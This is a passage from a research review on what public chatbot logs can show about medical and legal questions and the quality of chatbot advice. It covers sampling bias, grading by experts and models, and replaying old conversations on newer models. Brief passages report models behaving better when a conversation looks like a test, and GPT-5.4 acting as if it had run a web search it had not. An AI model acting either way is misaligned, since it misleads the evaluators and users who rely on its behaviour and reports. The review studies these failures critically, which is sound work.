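The same method could considerably lower Mohseni and Spanakis's figure of 71.1% for the share of legal conversations that seek guidance. If their sample has the make-up that Mohseni's thesis describes, its second half is a random draw of 1,061 from 6,195 candidates, and each conversation in that half stands for about 5.8. If all 972 guidance conversations came from the first half, and the second half held 306 legal conversations, the weighted share would be:

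972 / (1,061 + 306 × 5.84) ≈ 34%

Some of the 972 may have come from the second half, where each would count almost six times, so the real figure could be higher. The researchers could show whether it is by publishing the results for each half separately.

### Heavy users and duplicates

One person who uses a chatbot heavily can change a percentage a great deal. If 900 people have one conversation each, nine of them about health, and one chronically ill person has 100 conversations, all about health, then health makes up 10.9% of the conversations, but only 1.1% of the people asked about it.

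In a random sample of WildChat conversations, Mireshghallah and colleagues found that the most common task was writing stories. When they took only one conversation per hashed IP address, explanation was the most common. The Post similarly kept only each user's first prompt of the day.

Heavy users also make results less certain than they look. The usual formula treats the 1,000 conversations in the invented example as independent and gives a 95% interval of about 9% to 13%. A better method is the bootstrap by user. It draws 901 users at random from the original 901, with repeats allowed, keeps all their conversations and recalculates the share. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the shares form the interval. The ill person is absent from some draws and appears three times in others, so the interval runs from under 1% to about 26%.

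In the full version of WildChat-4.8M, including toxic conversations, Karnam and colleagues count 2.6 million users. Nearly 95% have a single conversation. The average is 1.8, but the standard deviation is 247.9, which means that a few addresses have enormous numbers. In the extreme case where each user only ever asks about one subject, the corpus would be as informative as this many independent conversations:

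number of users / (1 + (standard deviation / mean)²) = 2,641,054 / (1 + (247.9 / 1.8)²) ≈ 139

By the same formula, Karnam and colleagues' 300 volunteers are equivalent to about 129. Real users ask about more than one thing, so both corpora are more informative than the formula implies, but even millions of conversations don't guarantee a precise percentage.

Removing the busiest addresses solves most of this problem. Hicke and Tomlinson dropped 3,099 address hashes, about 0.2% of the total, and no remaining hash has more than 161 conversations. Even in the extreme case, the remaining conversations carry as much information as more than 15,000 independent ones. But this removal may also exclude some hospitals, universities or people with a long illness.

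Cruder fixes can remove conversations from unrelated users. One prolific WildChat user wrote about characters from the video game *Doki Doki Literature Club*. To remove these conversations, *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* excludes every conversation that mentions Natsuki, Sayori, Monika or Yuri. This would also remove a conversation in which a woman asks whether her employer may dismiss her colleague Monika.

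Removing duplicates also requires care. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* removes about 331,000 exact copies from WildChat-4.8M, 10% of the standard release. Removing exact copies is fairly safe, because two people who ask the same thing rarely get exactly the same reply. Removing every question with a common opening is riskier, since many people may begin with "What should I do if my landlord". But leaving templated conversations in also distorts the result. If the 39% of conversations that Hicke and Tomlinson classify as templated contain no health questions, a health share of 3% for the whole release becomes 4.9% for the rest.

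### Do weighting and recruited panels help?

The easiest remedy is to weight conversations so that each country or language counts in proportion to its real number of users. In the histories that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella collected, for example, health made up 11.6% of conversations in Brazil and 5.4% in Pakistan. An equal mix of the two gives 8.5%, and a mix that is four-fifths Brazilian gives 10.4%.

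Weighting corrects only for characteristics researchers can observe. It can give Americans the right weight in WildChat, but they are still people who found a free chatbot on Hugging Face, and researchers can't weight by age, sex or income. For LMSYS-Chat-1M, they would have to weight by language, which is a poor substitute for country, since an English speaker with a tenancy problem could be in England or Nigeria. If a country has few users in the corpus, giving them a large weight also magnifies whatever is unusual about them.

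Recruited panels, such as groups of data donors, solve some of these problems because researchers can choose the participants and ask their age and sex. Karnam and colleagues recruited volunteers through Prolific and paid $5 for a conversation history. Health was the most common topic, at 10.1% of conversations, and mental health made up another 5.7%.

These volunteers aren't typical either. They are 61% male, and only four of the 300 are 65 or older, when people tend to have more illnesses and more reason to think about wills. Each volunteer needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, which only 837 of WildChat's 2.6 million users would meet. This requirement probably raises the health share, since health made up about 8.0% of use among Copilot's most active users, compared with 6.5% among occasional ones.

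People with the most sensitive chat histories may refuse to donate them, or delete some conversations first. The topic labels add further error, since GPT-4o got the topic right in 70% of the 50 conversations that Karnam and colleagues checked. Karnam and colleagues describe their results as signs of broader trends rather than precise measurements, and they won't share the histories.

The donation studies are still a useful check because their biases differ from WildChat's. In the studies by Sehgal and colleagues and by Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, the share of health questions ranges from 5.4% to 11.6%, compared with 4.1% and 4.7% in the two estimates for WildChat. Definitions vary, but these figures suggest that WildChat understates the share, perhaps by half.

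None of these studies has a comparable check for law. JUSTICE's survey is better balanced than any of the corpora, but it collected conversations only from people who had used a chatbot for a legal dispute, so it can't show how common legal questions are among everything people ask.

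## What can a chat log show about the quality of the advice?

A chat log can show whether a chatbot handled a question as a careful doctor or lawyer would, for example by asking about allergies before discussing an antibiotic. It usually can't show whether the advice was right for the person who asked.

No study appears to have systematically graded the medical or legal replies in WildChat or LMSYS-Chat-1M. Paruchuri and colleagues focused on users' messages because some replies were years old. Mohseni and Spanakis removed the replies before labelling because they were studying how people phrase legal requests. The evidence about quality therefore comes from donated conversations, new answers to recorded questions, test cases and experiments.

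### Duties a reader can check

Doctors and lawyers carry out some of their duties by talking, so a reader can check in a transcript whether a chatbot did the same. Five of these duties are useful for grading:

| Duty | Medical example | Legal example |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for missing facts | Ask whether the person with leftover amoxicillin is allergic to penicillin | Ask what the lease says about notice |
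| Correct a false premise | Explain that antibiotics don't cure a cold | Explain that a landlord's notice is not a court order |
| Recognize urgency | Send a two-month-old with a fever above 38°C to emergency care | Point out that the time to appeal runs out on Friday |
| State limits and jurisdiction | Admit that a chatbot can't look inside an ear | Say that the answer applies to England and may be wrong for Scotland |
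| Refer the person on | Say which kind of clinician to see, and how soon | Suggest a legal aid organization or an immigration lawyer |

The fever example comes from *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), which counts an answer as problematic if it leaves out a warning like this.

In *(A)I Am Not a Lawyer, But…*, Cheong, Xia and colleagues (2024) asked 20 legal experts how a chatbot should answer 33 realistic legal questions, many of them from a Reddit forum. The experts wanted chatbots to ask follow-up questions and to consider where the user lives. They also wanted chatbots to warn users that these conversations aren't protected like those with a lawyer, so a court could order the company to hand them over.

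Most of these experts were happy for a chatbot to give legal information but reluctant to let it give an opinion. They thought it could say that drunk driving is illegal in Washington state, but not whether a drunk person who fell asleep in a parked car had broken that law. The most common legal request in WildChat is for advice about the user's own rights and options, so a grader who agreed with the experts would mark down many of the answers that users most wanted.

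A chatbot can perform all five duties and still give bad advice, because the transcript contains only the user's version of the facts. A tenant may say that the landlord never gave notice when the notice is in a letter the tenant hasn't opened. The transcript also doesn't show whether the tenant understood the answer, acted on it, or kept the flat. A later message sometimes shows a misunderstanding, but more than half of the conversations in HealthChat-11K have no later message.

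### One reply, duty by duty

Paruchuri and colleagues describe a reply in HealthChat-11K that gave a parent instructions for a procedure just after saying that only professionals should do it. They don't name the procedure or print the conversation, so readers can't grade the reply on most of the duties from their account.

An invented exchange shows how the grading would work. A parent writes, "My three-year-old has had a boil on his leg since Monday and he feels hot. Can I lance it at home with a needle?" The chatbot replies that only a doctor or nurse should lance a boil. It then explains how to sterilize the needle, open the boil and dress the wound, and suggests seeing a doctor if the leg hasn't healed in a week.

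| Duty | What the chatbot did | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for missing facts | Asked nothing about the child's temperature, spreading redness or other illnesses | Not met |
| Correct a false premise | Said that parents shouldn't do this, then explained how | Partly met |
| Recognize urgency | Ignored the possible fever and suggested waiting a week | Not met |
| State limits and jurisdiction | Said who should do the procedure, but not that a chatbot can't examine the child (jurisdiction hardly matters here) | Partly met |
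| Refer the person on | Mentioned a doctor, but only as a fallback | Partly met |

The table has no row for the instructions, which are the most dangerous part of the reply. A more polished reply could ask about the redness, take the fever seriously and recommend a clinic that afternoon, but still give the same instructions. It would score well on nearly every duty, and a parent who followed it might still cut a child.

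Graders therefore need a separate rule for harmful content. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* counts a reply as legal advice if any part of it is legal advice, whatever disclaimers come with it. Under a similar rule for dangerous instructions, the invented reply would fail, and the real one probably would too.

But such a rule can be too strict. Instructions for removing a splinter are harmless, and a parent who is a day's travel from the nearest clinic may be safer with instructions than without. Someone reading the log can recognize the first kind of case from the name of the procedure, but can recognize the second only if the parent mentions where they are.

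### Grading by experts

Doctors and lawyers are the obvious people to grade the advice. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, 15 physicians graded four chatbots' answers to patients' questions. The physicians saw the answers in random order and under random identifiers, which made it harder for them to favour a particular company's chatbot.

However, only one physician graded the chatbots' answers to each question. The two clinicians who reviewed HealthChat's leading questions disagreed on about a quarter of them, so a different physician might well have graded many of the answers differently.

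Expert grading is also slow. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* estimated that labelling its 26,910 replies by hand would take almost 31 weeks of full-time work, so it used a language model to label them all.

### Grading by language models

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella have come closest to grading real medical replies on a large scale. They used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to rate ChatGPT's replies in their 15,555 donated health conversations from 1 to 7, based on how likely and how severe any harm was and whether the reply contained adequate safeguards. They chose Gemini so that OpenAI's models wouldn't be used to grade their own answers.

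Most conversations scored well, with a median of 6. But the share scoring 3 or lower, which the researchers call high-risk, ranged from 20.6% in Nigeria to 26.3% in Pakistan. The high-risk share was 33–48% for questions about symptoms or managing a condition, and 8–12% for general health information.

These figures are shares of conversations, and each conversation gets the score of its worst reply. Longer conversations therefore have more chances to fail, just as they have more chances to set off a toxicity filter.

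One of the researchers read 400 of the conversations and found a specific fault in all 128 that Gemini had labelled high-risk. Perfect agreement is weaker evidence when the reviewer is looking for a fault to explain a high-risk label. The check also doesn't measure how many dangerous replies Gemini missed.

The researchers then gave Gemini a profile of each user, based on their earlier conversations, and had it score the replies again. The share of high-risk conversations rose by 13 to 17 percentage points. About one in four conversations first rated safe were now rated unsafe for the person who asked. Fasting, for example, poses a small risk to most adults but a serious one to someone with an eating disorder.

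A quarter of the conversations that had looked safe, or about 19% of all conversations, moved to high-risk. That is more than the net rise, so a few percent must have moved from high-risk to safe. In some of these the profile may have been reassuring, but in others Gemini may have scored the same reply differently the second time. ChatGPT may also have lacked access to the earlier conversations when it answered.

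Even so, the result is a problem for grading the advice in WildChat. Most of its hashed IP addresses appear with only one conversation, so a grader could usually produce only the first kind of score, which seems to miss many of the dangerous replies.

### Real questions about security and privacy

The study that has done most to grade advice on WildChat questions covers digital security and privacy, not medicine or law. In *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild*, Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026) found 14,727 messages on these topics and selected 270 that asked for advice. The models that wrote the recorded replies were outdated, so the researchers put each question to five newer models, ten times each, and graded those answers instead.

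Two language models drafted a checklist of yes-or-no criteria for every question, and two researchers merged the drafts. Three models then scored the answers from 1 to 10, where 7 or more means good:

| Model | Average score | Questions with an average of at least 7 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 8.67 | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 8.52 | 94% |
| Claude 4.7 | 8.47 | 91% |
| Qwen 3 | 7.90 | 77% |
| Llama 4 | 6.71 | 47% |

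The judges were GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 and Claude 4.7. GPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 each scored their own answers highest, while Claude 4.7 scored GPT 5.5's highest. Kim and colleagues averaged the three judges' scores, which reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. A version of GPT 5.5 also helped write the checklists. The order of the top three models therefore means little, but Llama 4's gap of almost two points is too large to dismiss as bias.

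The judges' ratings also differed on harmful content. Some users had asked how to get around a ban or a block, such as the website filter on a school laptop. In one set of ten answers from Llama 4, GPT 5.5 marked five as breaking the checklist's ethical requirements, Gemini 3.1 marked three and Claude 4.7 marked one. A study with a single judge could have reported any of these numbers. Ratings could differ in the same way on whether a chatbot should have given a parent instructions for a medical procedure.

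Because each model answered ten times, the study also shows how much a single recorded reply depends on chance. One user had asked whether HTTPS, the encrypted version of the web's basic protocol, makes a site safe. Claude 4.7 once answered that HTTPS guarantees both encryption and a check of the site's domain, and another time that it guarantees only encryption. Both answers scored at least 9. A log contains only one of these answers, even though the next user to ask may get the other.

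However, consistent answers are not necessarily good ones. Llama 4 had the lowest scores but gave consistent answers to 97.4% of the questions, more than any other model. It also once misread "dox", which means to publish someone's private details, as the antibiotic doxycycline.

### Checking the claims one by one

Graders can also break a reply into separate factual claims and look each one up. *WildClaims* did only the first step, for 3,000 English conversations from WildChat that weren't about mathematics or code. GPT-4.1 extracted claims from the chatbots' 7,587 replies, and the researchers then estimated how many of the claims were worth checking against an outside source, since some factual claims, such as "Cows drink water", don't need to be looked up.

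The dataset has 121,905 claims, but that is the sum of two methods applied to the same replies, so it must count many claims twice. The methods gave quite different results:

| | Simple extraction prompt | Method designed for verifiable claims |
|---|---|---|
| Claims extracted | 31,108 | 90,797 |
| Conversations with at least one claim | 45.1% | 79.0% |
| Claims worth checking, according to people | 40% | 64% |
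| Conversations with a claim worth checking, conservative estimate | 18% | 51% |
| The same, according to GPT-4.1's labels | 32–41% | 64–76% |

The conservative estimates are the second row multiplied by the third, which assumes that no conversation contains more than one claim. The third row is based on only 100 claims per method, so the 18% could easily be 14% or 22%.

*WildClaims* counted claims worth checking but didn't check whether they were true, so none of these figures is an error rate. The figures also describe WildChat as a whole, where only 1.2% of the sampled messages were requests for advice. They do show that false claims could reach people who weren't asking for facts. One user asked for a fake lawsuit about being punched in a park in Ontario, and the chatbot cited a "Torture Act" that doesn't exist, an error anyone could catch with a list of Ontario's statutes.

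Claim checking is much worse at catching omissions than at catching false statements. Every sentence in a reply about amoxicillin could be true even though the chatbot never asked about allergies.

### What attorneys noticed

*Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* combines a large automatic audit with a small expert one. Its test set, UPLBench, is named after the unauthorized practice of law, the offence of giving legal advice without a licence. The researchers collected 65 American court decisions about people who had done this in immigration, bankruptcy, personal injury, foreclosure and family law. They retold each client's situation in the first person and wrote three requests to go with it.

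They sent these to 23 models, with and without the user's location, and repeated everything three times. A language model classified 58.4% of the replies as containing legal advice. The share ranged from 20.3% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to 88.5% for DeepSeek R1. In 81.0% of the replies, the chatbot suggested a lawyer or another source of legal help, but only 61.5% made the suggestion firmly.

The referral rate typically fell by about 13 percentage points after the first reply, so a researcher who grades only the first reply in each conversation will see the chatbots at their most cautious.

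The 58.4% figure measures how often chatbots crossed a legal line, regardless of how good their answers were. The labels are also imperfect. Two of the researchers agreed fairly well on a test set (kappa 0.78), but the model's labels matched each of theirs less closely (0.62 and 0.59).

To assess the quality of the advice, the researchers asked four attorneys to comment on ten transcripts each. The attorneys stressed that the chatbots hadn't gathered enough facts to give sound advice. They also found a made-up document, a fault similar to the invented citations that lawyers who worry about chatbots usually mention. The attorneys gave no scores, so their comments don't show how common any fault was.

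After a car accident, people tend to talk about broken bones. A personal injury attorney would also ask about neurological symptoms, but the chatbots didn't. Homeowners facing foreclosure asked how to stop the sale, and several chatbots suggested measures such as bankruptcy. A foreclosure attorney would first ask about the owner's finances, since some people would do better to delay the foreclosure and sell the house themselves.

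An immigration attorney thought the chatbot in one transcript shouldn't have asked about arrests and overstayed visas without any guarantee of confidentiality. A lawyer would need the same facts, but the law protects what clients tell their lawyers. Graders therefore can't simply reward a chatbot for every question it asks.

The attorneys may have judged the transcripts harshly. Each read the original court case before the transcripts, so they knew how badly unlicensed advice can end. Lawyers also have an interest in who may give legal advice, and according to the paper, they file more complaints about unlicensed practice than consumers do. Still, the questions about neurological symptoms and the owner's finances seem like ones any competent adviser would ask.

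### Experiments that supply the missing facts

In an experiment, researchers can write the patient's story themselves, so they know the right answer and every fact that the user leaves out. Bean and colleagues did this with medical scenarios, in a study that *Towards Better Health Conversations* summarizes. The models were highly accurate when they received a full scenario directly, but accuracy in identifying the condition fell by more than half when ordinary people acted out the same scenarios with them. People did no better with a chatbot than without one.

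Much of the gap arose because the participants had trouble giving the chatbot the necessary context. The chatbot's reply may then be sensible given what the user typed, and a grader who hadn't seen the scenario might give it a good mark.

A participant acting out an illness knows only what the scenario contains, while a patient can press on the sore spot and report what happens. But patients may be frightened or in pain, so it is unclear whether they would do better or worse than participants.

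*Towards Better Health Conversations* describes Google's attempt to solve the problem by making the chatbot ask more questions. In the main test, 130 American adults brought their own health questions to two chatbots in random order. One was the ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the other was Wayfinding AI, a version Google had trained to ask for context. Wayfinding AI asked a clarifying question in 87.7% of its first replies, compared with 8.0% for the ordinary version.

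Participants found Wayfinding AI more helpful and better tailored to their situation. When they wanted to know the cause of a symptom, their conversations were also longer, averaging 5.0 turns instead of 3.3. But they had no clear preference about which chatbot to use next time.

We can't tell from the ratings whether Wayfinding AI was more accurate. A chatbot that asks many questions may seem thorough and still be wrong, and the participants might not notice, since they were asking because they didn't know the answer. Wayfinding AI also had a different layout, with its questions in one column and its best answer so far in another, so the training may not be the only reason for its ratings.

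Google's earlier interviews suggest that layout greatly affects whether people answer an AI's clarifying questions. In the first round, a prototype asked several questions before giving its answer, and all ten participants answered at least one. In the second round, the questions came in or after longer answers, and only one participant in ten answered them directly. Some hadn't noticed them, and one took them for "rhetorical questions". Someone judging the advice from a chat log would credit both prototypes with asking clarifying questions.

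## What can conversations with older models say about current ones?

Old conversations are still a good source of questions, but their answers come from chatbots that few people now use. In December 2026, people use models such as OpenAI's GPT-6.2, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4. WildChat-4.8M ends in July 2025 with GPT-4.1 mini, and LMSYS-Chat-1M ends in August 2023. According to the dataset page for *WildChat-4.8M-Full*, the version that includes toxic conversations, only 122,921 conversations (2.6%) are with reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Most leading models now work this way. Hicke and Tomlinson used only conversations from before September 2024 to avoid most of the bot traffic, so the cleanest part of the corpus is even older.

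A chat corpus becomes outdated as chatbots change how they answer and people change what they ask. Researchers can get new answers by replaying the recorded questions on a newer model, but updating the questions is harder because new ones have to come from new users.

### How the answers have changed

The clearest evidence concerns medical disclaimers. For *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) collected 500 questions that patients commonly type into search engines and symptom checkers, with 100 each on symptoms, emergencies, medication, mental health and test results. They put every question to each model three times between February and April 2025. They counted a disclaimer only if the answer made clear that the model was not a medical professional or could not give medical advice.

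| Year of model | Models | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 26.3% |
| 2023 | GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, Grok Beta | 12.4% |
| 2024 | Nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7.5% |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok 3 | 0.97% |

The decline looks smoother than it was because one 2024 model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, gave a disclaimer in 57.2% of its answers. If the 7.5% for 2024 is a simple average, as the figures for the other years are, the remaining eight models averaged about 1.3%. OpenAI's models make a better comparison because they come from one company. Their rate fell from 26.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 16.5% for GPT-4 and zero for GPT-4.5.

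The change matters most for mental health, where GPT-3.5 Turbo gave a disclaimer in 80.7% of its answers. A researcher who read only WildChat's early replies could easily conclude that chatbots nearly always give one. The rate in WildChat may differ, because the corpus contains several versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and the study tested the version OpenAI offered in 2025.

An answer without a disclaimer isn't necessarily worse. Sharma and colleagues deliberately didn't count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer, so an answer that sent someone to hospital could be recorded as having none. Their results show that chatbots stopped describing their own limits, but not that they stopped referring people to doctors.

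We also can't assume that the trend continued. Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges of Auditing*, counted answers in which the model said "I can't" or "I cannot" about itself. When they called the models directly, these made up 10% of GPT-5.3's answers and 42% of GPT-5.4's. This measure is looser, since it would include "I can't see your rash", but it shows that cautious language can come back. *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test of health chatbots that includes GPT-5.5, lists excessive disclaimers among the faults that otherwise strong systems can have.

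The advice may also have become less safe. In the donated histories that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella studied, the share of high-risk health conversations rose at each step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o to GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries. It then fell with GPT-5.2 in India and Nigeria, although no country had more than 282 conversations with that model. The "mini" models were riskier than the full-sized ones.

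Conversations with newer models scored worse, though this doesn't establish that newer models give worse advice. The pattern held after the researchers adjusted for country and type of question, and it also appeared among people who moved from one model to the next. But these people may have asked harder questions as they came to trust ChatGPT. Newer models may also keep conversations going for longer, which leaves more chances for a bad reply, and the study scored each conversation by its worst one. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of the model from the effect of when people used it. A replay could separate them, because every model would get the same questions.

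### How the questions have changed

People write differently to a chatbot once they are used to it. In *Show or Tell?*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) followed 2,092 WildChat users who had started at least ten conversations over more than two weeks. For users who made at least twenty requests, they compared the first with the twentieth. First requests were often a bare instruction, while later ones more often included background or pasted text. Users also settled into habits, and each request increasingly resembled the one before it.

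If people who ask for advice do the same, they may now leave out fewer facts than the people in HealthChat-11K did. But the study excluded direct factual questions, which probably ruled out many short medical ones, and it covered only English requests to WildChat.

Models influence what people write. When a new version of GPT-4 arrived in WildChat, users began to phrase their requests in more similar ways, even when they wrote to GPT-3.5 Turbo, which hadn't changed. Around March 2024, after another change of models, their phrasing became much more varied. A question from 2023 therefore partly reflects what people thought a chatbot could do then.

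New products also make new questions possible. OpenAI introduced a health section of ChatGPT in January 2026 and made it widely available in the United States that July. According to Pu and colleagues, users can connect their medical records and data from wellness apps. They might then ask, "Is my potassium still too high?" without giving a number. WildChat has no records or uploaded files, so this question would make little sense there.

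Users of Google's Gemini app seem to make similar requests. Sayres and colleagues based question templates on common patterns of use in the app, and these included interpreting lab results and clinical documents. It is unclear how much the overall mix of medical or legal questions has changed since 2023. Donated chat histories could help measure this, since those in Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's study span more than three years.

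### Three ways to replay a conversation

Replaying an old conversation with a current model is simple when the user sent only one message, but harder when the user responded to something the old model said. In an invented example, a tenant writes, "My landlord wants me out in two weeks. Can he do that?" The old model assumes that the tenant is American and answers that most states require 30 days' notice. The tenant replies, "I'm in Leeds. Does the 30 days still apply?" A more careful model would have started by asking where the tenant lives, so the question about the 30 days would not follow from what it had said.

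A researcher could give the new model only the tenant's opening message. This is the fairest comparison, because the tenant wrote that message before any model had replied. It would show whether the new model asks about location, but not what advice it would give after the tenant answered.

The second method keeps the recorded conversation up to the tenant's second message and has the new model write the next reply. The old answer is presented to the new model as its own. The conversation mentions Leeds only because the old model made a mistake, and the new model has to correct a claim it might never have made. The result is useful as a measure of how well the new model recovers from another model's error, but it doesn't show how the new model would have handled the tenant from the start.

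One variation keeps the user's messages unchanged but puts the new model's own replies in the history. *regenerate-responses*, from the software tool vLLM, works this way. In the example, the new model would ask where the tenant lives, and the tenant's next message would instead ask about 30 days that nobody had mentioned. If the model then gave a confused reply, the method would have caused it.

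In the third method, another language model plays the tenant and responds to whatever the new model says. The conversation makes sense again, but the simulated tenant has to invent facts that the right answer may depend on, such as whether there is a written lease or any unpaid rent. The simulator may also explain the problem more clearly than a frightened tenant would, making the chatbot look better than it is. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) uses Petri, an auditing tool that simulates users in this way, but in scenarios written for the purpose.

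In HealthChat-11K, 55% of conversations have only one turn, so replaying the opening message covers them completely. But the dataset has about 25,000 user messages in 11,000 conversations, so about 14,000 messages, or 56%, come after a recorded reply.

Mohseni and Spanakis found that in 31.4% of the legal conversations where users seek guidance, they first ask for it after the opening message. Replaying only the opening messages would miss those requests. Users would probably have made some of them whatever the chatbot said, such as a question about a son's citizenship in a conversation that began with McDonald's. Other requests must depend on the chatbot's earlier replies.

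### Does replay work at scale?

A university can afford to replay a million conversations. In *WILDCHAT-50M* (Feuer and Hegde, 2025), 54 models each held more than a million conversations by responding to WildChat users' unchanged messages. The work took about two months and 10,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips, an average of about two-thirds of a second of chip time per conversation. At that rate, one model could answer all of HealthChat-11K in around two hours on a single chip.

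The models in WildChat-50M are themselves out of date, since their makers released them between July 2023 and November 2024. Feuer and Hegde wanted training data and didn't grade the medical or legal advice. They found that different models' replies were unusually similar to one another. That similarity doesn't establish that the choice of model hardly matters, because two nearly identical replies can still give different doses of a drug.

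OpenAI has tested whether replays of old conversations predict what current models do in real use. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had each of five OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.4, write new final replies to about 100,000 WildChat conversations. Another model checked the replies for 19 kinds of bad behaviour. The researchers then compared the rates of these behaviours with those in actual ChatGPT conversations.

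Rates estimated from WildChat were roughly right. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports that these estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, so if the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical estimate would be about 4 or 24. Estimates from recent ChatGPT conversations were wrong by a factor of 1.75. In 63.9% of cases, the WildChat estimates also correctly predicted which of two models would do better, compared with 50% for guessing.

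This is encouraging for a corpus that was two to three years old, but it is weak evidence about medical or legal advice. The 19 categories include unsafe content about mental health and self-harm, but none covers a wrong dose or a missed legal deadline. The closest category to an invented statute is "fabricated facts", which Sheahan and Carroll group with five others linked to models that use tools and carry out long tasks. Errors for those six categories were about 37 times as large as for the rest.

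Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve their estimates. That may not hold for medical and legal questions, where the right answer often depends on a fact that comes out later in the conversation.

Replays are also harder for models to recognize as tests than ordinary tests, which they can often identify. In one experiment, a detector labeled at least 98.9% of conversations from standard tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations. The rate for replays of real conversations was much closer to 5.4%. A model may behave better than usual when a conversation looks like a test, so the advice it gives there may not be typical. However, the experiment used recent ChatGPT conversations, and references to 2023 might make a WildChat replay easier to spot.

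No published study appears to have replayed HealthChat-11K or WildChat's legal questions on the models people use in December 2026. Kim and colleagues' work on security and privacy questions comes closest among the WildChat studies. In medicine, Pu and colleagues sent 50 patients' questions from an online consultation site to GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4. They finished their main experiment on April 22, 2026, the day before OpenAI released GPT-5.5. By August, ChatGPT no longer offered the version of GPT-5.4 they had tested. Replays therefore go out of date as quickly as recorded answers, but researchers can repeat them on newer models.

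### What a replay leaves out

Researchers usually replay questions through an API, which lets a program call the model directly. ChatGPT users get the same model with OpenAI's hidden instructions, and perhaps with web search, memories of earlier conversations and extra safeguards.

To measure how much the route affects the answers, Pu and colleagues asked each of their 50 questions three times by each route. GPT-5.3 asked the patient for more information in 54% of its answers through the API, 76% in ordinary ChatGPT and 91% in the health section. GPT-5.4 did so more often through the API (77%) than in ChatGPT (52%). A researcher who graded chatbots on whether they ask for missing facts could therefore rank the two models differently depending on the route.

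The medical content differed much less. The researchers listed the diagnoses, tests and other clinical concepts in each answer and measured the overlap between pairs of answers. Two GPT-5.3 answers to the same question shared about 65% of their concepts when both came from the API or both from ChatGPT, and 62% when one came from each. An API replay may therefore be a fair guide to which conditions and tests a chatbot mentions, but a poor guide to how it deals with the patient.

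Web search adds more variation. When GPT-5.4 answered the same question twice by the same route, only 17–18% of the web pages it cited were the same. Across different routes, the overlap was 11%. Replaying a tenant's question about eviction therefore can't show which pages that tenant saw.

The experiment left out memory and medical records, which could make a bigger difference. Pu and colleagues mention a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT tailored its answers to a user's religion and failed to recommend immediate care for a pulmonary embolism, a dangerous blood clot in the lung. Replaying only the user's last message would not reproduce the alleged behavior. The health section also failed to activate for eight of the 50 questions, and all eight were about another person's health. A parent asking about a child may therefore get a different service from a patient asking about themselves.

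Even OpenAI finds it hard to copy these conditions. Williams and colleagues excluded conversations with attached files, which rules out any with a photo of a rash or an uploaded contract. Their worst prediction was of how often GPT-5.4 would use the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. They expected this in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test setup and ChatGPT. If the setup had matched perfectly, no estimate would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5.

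That result comes from replaying fairly recent ChatGPT conversations, so it doesn't show that the age of WildChat is harmless. Outside researchers may also do worse with WildChat than OpenAI did, because Sheahan and Carroll ran their replays with the company's full safety system, which an outsider can't do.

A replay through the API is a better match for WildChat's original chatbots, which also used an API. *RAW* (2026) adds that WildChat records the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects the choice of words. Nearly all the conversations in the groups it studied had the same temperature, so a researcher can copy it. Visitors to the LMSYS site could change the temperature, and LMSYS-Chat-1M doesn't record what they chose.

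### When a model has already seen the questions

A replay is a less reliable test if the model learned from the same conversations during training, a problem known as contamination. Developers have certainly used WildChat for this:

- Ai2's *The WildChat Dataset* describes a version of Meta's Llama 2 that learned from the corpus to predict both the users' messages and the replies.
- Feuer and Hegde trained a small Llama 3.1 model on a mixture that included 246,750 WildChat conversations, with new replies from the Chinese model Qwen 2.5.
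- A Hugging Face user, xiaoqingsun004, in *Olmo-WildChat*, trained a version of Ai2's Olmo 3 on 10,000 of the conversations.

These are small open models whose makers disclosed that they trained them on WildChat. Outsiders don't know whether GPT-6.2, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4 were also trained on it.

On an exam, contamination usually raises the score because the model has trained on the correct answers. WildChat contains whatever GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4 replied, right or wrong, so a model trained on those replies may repeat outdated advice. If the model trained on improved replies, it may do better than it would on a new question. Contamination could also make a simulated user unreliable, because a model trained to predict WildChat users' messages might reproduce what the real user wrote next.

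Researchers can check for memorization by changing details in a conversation that shouldn't affect the quality of the answer, such as the name of the drug or the city. If the answers get much better or worse, the model may have memorized the original. Researchers can also use conversations that took place after the model finished training, but for current models that requires a much newer corpus than WildChat.

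### Are newer shared conversations a better choice?

The most obvious source of newer conversations is *sharetrawl*. Its maintainers estimate that other public collections are 6 to 12 months behind current use. As of December 2026, WildChat-4.8M is 16 months behind.

Recent conversations come with weaker consent. One from last month may also describe an illness or a court case that is still going on, so exposing it could do more harm than exposing one from 2023.

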